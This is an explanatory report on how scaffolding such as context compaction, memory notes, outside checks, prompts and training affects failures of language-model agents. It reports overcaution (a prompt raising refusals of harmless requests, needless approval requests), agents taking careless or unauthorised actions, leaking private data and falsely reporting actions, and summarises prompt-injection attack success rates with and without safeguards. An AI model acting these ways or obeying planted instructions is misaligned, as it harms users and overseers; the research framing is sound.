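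In a larger test, summaries and other ways of shortening the context kept only 17% of such rules on average. The test's design may partly explain this, because many of the long histories were separate conversations joined together, so a rule from the beginning could look out of date. But in 126 cases with rules from real software projects, none of these methods kept more than 28.6%. Having a model extract the rules separately and attach them to the summary preserved more than 90% of the rules, without changing the summariser or the main model.

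Stronger models also lose rules in this way. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, the agents had to recreate a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or build on the original's code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth.

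The loss barely showed in task scores. Starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can check its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

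Software can sometimes save space in the context window without rewriting anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarising them, at lower cost. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that study left the original prompt in place, so the agent could not lose its rules. With placeholders, the agent does lose the old tool results and may have to run a command again to recover them.

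### Notes and stored memories

Agents can also keep notes in files, which remain available after compaction and in later sessions. But a file only helps if the agent opens it at the right time. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the agent where to find it. This did no better than the summary alone. On a test of reproducing research papers, adding the saved history seemed to lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24.

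Stored notes can also become misleading. Suppose an agent records that a colleague thinks a report can go to a client, subject to the manager's approval. If the software later shortens this to "the report can go to the client", the agent may send it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with how much authority it carries eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. In another study the paper cites, memory systems that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Cancelling the outdated entries solved this.

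### When the memory is wrong

A memory can also contain an error. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would check its memory against the original records. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 30 questions about past work and ran each one three times. The model received no note, a correct note, or a note in which the researchers had corrupted one fact that determined the answer. In every case it could search the original records up to eight times.

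| | Correct, no note | Correct, good note | Correct, corrupted note | Used the archive, corrupted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| After training on examples | 28.9% | 92.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 74.4% |

With a corrupted note, the three versions gave 9, 13 and 12 correct answers out of 90. Every correct answer came from a run in which the model went back to the archive and found the relevant evidence. This is partly a result of the design, since the note supplied a wrong answer and a model that didn't check the archive had little other information to use.

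The original model searched the archive in 59 of its 90 runs with a corrupted note, but still answered incorrectly in 50 of those 59. With no note, it always searched, yet it answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding and using the evidence, which the model didn't have to do when it had a good note.

Minghan Wang and colleagues had trained the model on shopping tasks with misleading instructions, which had nothing to do with memory. They first used examples of the right next action, then rewards for a successful purchase. The gain of three or four correct answers is too small to establish much, especially with only 30 different questions. The change in when the model searched is more interesting. Before training, it used the archive in 65.6% of runs with corrupted notes and 72.2% of runs with good ones. After both stages of training,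 it used the archive in 74.4% of runs with corrupted notes and 66.7% of runs with good ones, and it still answered nearly all the questions correctly when the note was good. It had become a little better at choosing which notes to check, but not much better at finding the correct answer.

### Fresh starts and separate checks

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to list everything the user has requested, then starting a new conversation with that list, which leaves the old wrong answers behind. Their tests suggest that a complete list could restore most of the lost performance, since models given all the pieces in one message did nearly as well as with the original instruction. But the model writes the list and may leave out rules, as it does when summarizing. The user can read and correct the list before starting again, which rarely happens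 with automatic compaction. Starting again also discards useful work unless the list includes it or the model can open the same files in the new conversation.

A separate checker that stores the rule doesn't need to keep track of the conversation. A program can count bullet points and send back a reply with too many. An email system can block deletions until the user clicks a button, even if the agent's summary has lost the instruction to ask first. Such checks work only for rules that code can express, so a second model would be needed to judge whether an editor is still sceptical enough. They also catch violations without making the main model better at following the rule. *Models Recall What They Violate* uses the term "lock-in" for drift that persists despite attempts to correct it with a checkpoint or monitor.

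### Training on longer conversations

Kenneth Li and colleagues blamed instruction drift on models being trained mostly on single exchanges but used in long conversations. *DIAL* (2026) provides a fairly clean test of this idea. DIAL is a small trained component that adjusts a model's internal activity at every token to control how strongly it follows an instruction. The first version learned only from single replies, and its score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. A second version had the same design and goal, but half of its training requests came after one to four unrelated turns. It scored between 1.33 and 1.49 across all ten turns.

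Other developers train models together with the scaffolding that manages their context. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) used reinforcement learning on maths problems split over several turns, with the model keeping a running memory. The paper reports that the skill carried over to other long-context tasks. According to Salle and colleagues, the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, to write its own summaries during reinforcement learning. This should teach the model to retain whatever information it needs to earn the reward. If the reward depends only on working code, it doesn't similarly encourage the model to retain a rule such as "don't touch the database", so the training would also have to check whether the model obeyed the rule.

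## What separates the failures that scaffolding fixed from the rest

A calculator returns the exact product every time, but repeating a user's instructions recovers only part of the performance that models lose in long conversations. There are five possible explanations for such differences. Scaffolding might work when the model lacks an input, or when an outside check is easy to run. It might fail when using it requires the ability that is at fault. Training might gradually replace scaffolding, or some failures might have no remedy. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, so cases that seem to contradict it are the more informative test.

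### A missing input

The most intuitive explanation is that scaffolding gives the model something it lacks.

1. Some failures happen because the model lacks a fact, a record or an exact calculation.
2. Software can put the missing item into the context window.
3. A model that has the item will use it correctly.
4. Scaffolding therefore fixes failures that come from a missing input, and only those.

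This fits calculators and search. It also fits ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score rose steeply once the software stopped deleting its reasoning.

Misreported sources are harder to fit into this explanation, because the model already has the source. Leading models of late 2025 still failed roughly a third of the FACTS grounding test, even though they were given the document. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, since reporting a text accurately is a separate ability.

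Training seems to have improved that ability. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 automated investigations and found significantly less "input hallucination" than in earlier Claude models. The term means inventing or seriously misstating the contents of a file, a tool result or an earlier message.

The claim that scaffolding fixed only failures caused by missing input is also wrong. OpenAI's confirmation policy gave GPT-5.6 Sol no new information about its tasks, yet it removed 57% of the misaligned outcomes. Counting the policy itself as the missing input would make the explanation impossible to disprove, because every helpful prompt would then count as missing input.

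### A cheap outside check

Another explanation starts from what happens after the model has answered.

1. A program or database can check some answers at little cost, without relying on the model that wrote them.
2. Software can therefore check all such answers and reject the wrong ones.
3. Errors that are cheap to check should therefore disappear, while errors that are expensive to check persist.

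An easy check helps only if someone runs it and acts on the result. A faulty Lean proof fails to compile, so its author finds out at once. Anyone can look up a cited title in seconds, but a paper can be published without that check, and most reviewers don't look up every entry. Invented references therefore keep spreading through published papers.

A quick lookup can also create a lot of follow-up work. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated, or 39 in every 10,000. If a checker caught all 39 but also flagged 5% of the genuine references, it would raise about 498 false alarms, and someone would have to examine roughly 14 flags to find each invented reference. If it flagged only 0.5% of genuine references, that number would drop to about two. Authors and editors do this work, while later readers get most of the benefit, which may be another reason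 few people do it.

Easy checks also have a limit that better habits would not remove. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, a program detected every wrong graph colouring and identified the first error, but GPT-4 still had to find a correct colouring itself, and it solved only 37 of 100 problems.

### A failing ability that has to use the help

Some scaffolding works only if the model recognizes when to use it. A search tool doesn't help if the model doesn't notice that it needs to search, and neither does a written rule if the model doesn't see that it applies.

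1. Such scaffolding depends on the model using it well.
2. If the ability needed to use it is the one that is failing, the model will misuse the scaffolding too.
3. Such scaffolding therefore cannot fix that failure.

This explains why GPT-4 gained nothing from criticising its own graph colourings, and why GPT-5 got every question wrong when it skipped a search it needed. It may also explain why the confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, since a model that overlooks a confidential figure won't ask about it.

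Prompt injection has become much rarer in newer models, even though it looks like a perfect example of the argument. A warning against planted instructions works only if the model obeys the warning instead of the instructions, so the failure should have persisted if the argument covered every remedy.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) helps show where the improvement came from, because it reports results from Gray Swan's automated attacks on coding agents with and without Anthropic's added safeguards.

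| Successful attacks in coding | Model alone | With safeguards | Share removed by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 45.26% | 8.70% | 81% |
| Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 17.44% | 4.11% | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 12.71% | 2.99% | 76% |
| Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Mythos 5, with reasoning | 0.45% | 0.41% | 9% |

Mythos 5 without safeguards resisted these attacks better than either older model did with them. This is consistent with the argument about scaffolding, because training improved the failing ability itself rather than relying on it to make up for its own weakness. The older models' results also fit, because their safeguards did not depend on the main model's judgement. The evidence rules out only the stronger claim that nothing can fix a failure of this kind.

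The low rate for Mythos 5 may not last, because Gray Swan's stronger attacker later did far better against other Claude models. Newer models also did not always improve on older ones, since the earlier Mythos Preview had resisted every attempt in the same test.

### Training that replaces scaffolding

The idea that training will make scaffolding unnecessary draws on Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods that make use of growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers add their own knowledge because it helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper.

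1. Developers write scaffolding to make up for things that current models do badly.
2. As computation gets cheaper, training teaches later models to do these things unaided.
3. Scaffolding then adds nothing, or gets in the way.
4. The scaffolding for any particular failure is therefore temporary.

Sutton's essay predates this kind of scaffolding and supports only part of the argument. Sutton names two general methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search (exploring many possible solutions). A program that calls a model hundreds of times and keeps the best answer is doing this kind of search. The essay therefore gives more reason to expect hand-written rules to disappear than to expect all scaffolding to disappear.

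Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns developers that a harness's assumptions about what Claude cannot do go out of date as the model improves. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* quotes launch guidance describing prompts written for earlier models as "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5. Researchers at the University of Washington report in *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* that many scaffolding improvements tuned for one model help less, stop helping or do harm when a newer model replaces it.

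Developers can also use scaffolding to speed up this replacement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, had a teacher model analyze a student model's mistakes during reinforcement learning and add strategies and hints to the student's training prompts. The researchers then tested the student without this help.

The hints work by making hard tasks informative. In this type of training, the student attempts each task several times and learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of such a mixture is:

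1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *p*ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 8%. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, the chance rises to 94%. But if the hint gives away so much that every attempt succeeds, the student learns nothing, just as when every attempt fails.

Students trained with this help did better without it than students trained in the ordinary way, by 7.2 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 4.0 points on questions that required search. The help had to change as the student improved. On the household tasks, students trained with a fixed set of written skills scored 8.1 points lower than those trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues thus show how strategies can move from a prompt into the weights, although the student still needed a source to search when answering the search questions.

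#### A prompt that training has not replaced

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It updated the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer website, to correct this. According to Anthropic, the update largely fixed the problems, and the company was working on a remedy in training for later models.

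In the test, a Claude model plays the user in a long conversation, and the tested model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout. The first three rows below come from the June system card, and the last three come from Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1.

| Conversations handled appropriately | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
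| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |

Without the prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5. The margins of error in that column are 9 to 14 points, so a modest change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. But a model that no longer needed the prompt would have scored close to 94% without it. The prompt removed about 90% of Fable 5's failures and 85% of Fable 5.1's.

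In June, Anthropic's reviewers objected that the model suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, an approach clinicians dispute. The prompt made these suggestions less common, and by September training had reduced them even without the prompt. The prompt worked less well against replies that accepted self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic said it might address those in training.

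Three months is a short time, and a later model may still make the prompt unnecessary. Anthropic may also have had less reason to hurry once the prompt was working. With the prompt, however, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests across all subjects, compared with none without it.

#### Facts newer than the model

Waiting for a later model does not fix failures on recent facts. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a knowledge cut-off in June, so it was more than two months out of date at release. Its training data could not include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November. A later model can be trained on that proof, but it will lack whatever happened after its own cut-off. A later model also won't help with private information, such as whether a customer paid an invoice this morning.

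Training can teach a model when to search and how to read the results, but something outside the model must still supply information that the training data could not contain. The argument therefore applies to skills and habits but not to such information, and it doesn't apply well to permissions. A company blocks an agent from sending money without approval so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and it may want to keep that block however good the judgement becomes.

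New models can also need new scaffolding. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells developers to review instructions written for earlier models, and warns that accumulated cautions can make an agent ask for approvals it doesn't need. But it also recommends adding a new instruction, because Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing a long task. In a March 2026 post quoted in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026), Anthropic argued that the range of useful scaffolding "moves" rather than shrinks as models improve. The evidence from these prompts fits that description better than the idea that models steadily replace scaffolding.

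### Limits that no remedy can remove

The most pessimistic explanation is that some failures persist because they are unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof of this for hallucination. Slightly simplified, the proof has four steps.

1. A language model is a computable procedure that gives an output for every question.
2. For any list of such procedures that a program can generate, there is a computable set of right answers that every procedure on the list sometimes gets wrong.
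3. A hallucination is any output that differs from the right answer.
4. Every model on the list therefore hallucinates.

The second step uses a method called diagonalisation. The models and the questions are each listed in order. The right answer to question 1 is chosen to be one that model 1 does not give, the right answer to question 2 is one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every question after it. Training a model further or having it review its own answers doesn't help, because the resulting model is also on the list.

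The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the third step, which counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a right answer exists. Under the usual meaning, a model that abstains hasn't hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues make this point with the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. Such a program would be of little use as a general assistant, so the example shows that a developer can avoid hallucination, but not that they can do so without giving up much of the model's usefulness.

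The proof also constructs its correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. It shows that some such set of answers exists, but gives no reason to think that birthdays or court decisions form one. It also can't explain why Gemini 4 Argon guessed so much less often than Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience. Most models guess far more often than whatever minimum exists.

A limit on the model alone may not apply once scaffolding is added. A short program that calls a weak model can solve route-finding problems that a transformer probably cannot solve in one pass. A model cannot know from training what happened after its cut-off, but it can often find out by searching the web. CaMeL blocks certain planted instructions even though the model inside it remains vulnerable to them.

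### When models write the scaffolding

Researchers usually design scaffolds by hand, which makes it hard to separate the limits of scaffolding from those of the designer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had a range of models write scaffolding for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A typical question might ask where Anna thinks Ben will look for his keys.

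Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and could write any software. It ran its scaffold on the samples, studied the errors and revised the scaffold, repeating this for about five rounds on average. A person then ran the finished scaffold on a test of 3,900 questions from four benchmarks.

GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% across the benchmarks without scaffolding. All 57 scaffolds raised its score, to 76.3% on average. The best of them, which GPT-5.5 wrote, reached 91.2%. By comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without scaffolding, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 93.9% with a human-designed scaffold. The questions already contained the necessary information, so these gains are further evidence that scaffolding can do more than supply missing facts.

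Much of the gain came from moving the reasoning out of the model and into code. BigToM, for example, asks what a character will believe or do, and the answer often depends on whether the character saw something change. A builder can turn that into a rule. The table gives the average results of GPT-5.5's six scaffolds and, for the scaffolds that recorded it, the average share of questions that code or fixed rules answered.

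| Benchmark | No scaffolding | GPT-5.5's scaffolds | Answered by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3% | 100.0% | 94% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 56.9% | 80.3% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA (goals behind actions) | 41.2% | 84.2% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 46.9% | 85.7% | 36% |

Scaffolds that answered more questions by rule tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. The strongest builders wrote most of the rule-heavy scaffolds, which may explain some of this correlation. In one of these scaffolds, which scored 87.9%, code answered almost every question, replacing the weaker model much as a calculator replaces a model's arithmetic.

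Other popular techniques did less. Scaffolds that made the model reason step by step averaged 76.5%, and the rest averaged 75.8%. The seven that added a pass to verify answers averaged 67.9%, compared with 77.5% for the others. Since the builders chose their own techniques, these differences don't show that verification caused the lower scores.

Qian and colleagues then examined the errors that remained in eight of the strongest scaffolds. Accuracy was at least 95% on every type of BigToM question. On Hi-ToM it fell from 99.9% on questions with no nested beliefs to 70.0% on those with four levels of nesting, and on one type of MMToM-QA question about goals it was 68.0%. Qian and colleagues conclude that scaffolding works where a task has recurring structure that a builder can turn into rules, and that errors are concentrated where a task lacks such structure.

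The results within each benchmark support this better than the comparison between benchmarks. MuMA-ToM had the smallest share of answers from rules, yet GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored higher on it than on Hi-ToM. A program can also track nested beliefs in principle, so some errors may reflect rules that the builders failed to write. Together, the top scaffolds corrected 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's original errors. That figure overstates their effect because many questions had only two or three options, so some corrections must have been lucky guesses.

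GPT-5.4-mini also improved its own score by 17 to 22 points when it acted as the builder. It could not reliably answer the questions one at a time, but it could write software that helped it answer them, using the 195 known answers to find its mistakes. A model can make up for a weak ability if it can use a different one and test the result against outside evidence.

The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained less from scaffolding. Its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, and nearly all of the gain came from BigToM. The scaffold made it worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse in the matching tests. Rules that help a weak model can interfere with one that would have answered correctly without them.

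### Comparing the explanations

The table applies four questions to the main failures. The last column gives the effect of scaffolding in the clearest tests. "Most" means more than half of the failures.

| Failure | Was an input missing? | Is an outside check cheap? | Must the failing ability use the aid? | Did training move the rate? | Removed by scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Most |
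| Unknown or outdated facts | Yes | Yes | No, if software always searches | Not for later facts | Most |
| Invented references in answers | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Most |
| Misreporting a source in the context | No | No | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Guessing when unsure | No | No | No, for a consistency check | Yes | Most, in two models |
| Unsolved puzzles | No | Yes | Yes, to find a solution | Yes | Some |
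| False accounts of reasoning | Yes, but nobody can supply it | No | Yes | No clear gain | Little |
| False reports of actions | No | Yes, with a log | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Obeying planted instructions | No | No | Not for separate filters | Yes | Depends on model and attacker |
| Sycophancy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Most, in one narrow test |
| Instruction drift | No | For some rules | Yes | A little | Some |
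| Rules lost in summaries | Yes | Yes | No | Not measured | Most |
| Careless actions by agents | No | No | Yes | Yes | Most on GPT-5.6 Sol, little on Astra |
| Poor handling of self-harm conversations | No | No | Yes | No | Most |

Twelve of these failures have a clear enough result to count. Nine of the results can be predicted from whether using the aid requires the same ability that failed. Whether an input was missing predicts eight, and whether checking is easy predicts six or seven. The counts are close, and dividing the failures differently could change the order. The first explanation also explains why a model may still misreport a source it was given, or fail to solve a puzzle even with a perfect checker.

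Written prompts removed most of the failures in sycophancy, careless actions and self-harm conversations, even though the model had to apply each prompt with the same judgement that had been failing. The prompts probably worked because the models could already judge these cases correctly but did not do so by default. GPT-4, for instance, could already match the brand and generic names of drugs, but it used that knowledge to refuse mistaken requests only after a reminder. A prompt can only bring out an ability that the model already has. The weakness of this explanation is that developers often have to try a prompt to find out whether the model has the ability.

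Training changed, or probably changed, the rate of ten of the thirteen failures for which there is evidence. Some of that evidence is broad, such as Anthropic's report that hallucination and sycophancy both improved markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. But a lower rate doesn't mean that training has replaced the scaffolding. It came closest to doing so for careless actions, where the confirmation policy had little left to prevent with Astra. Whether a failure comes from an inherent limit is the worst predictor of whether scaffolding fixed it, because a model's ignorance of events after its cut-off is the firmest limit in the table and one of the easiest for scaffolding to get around.
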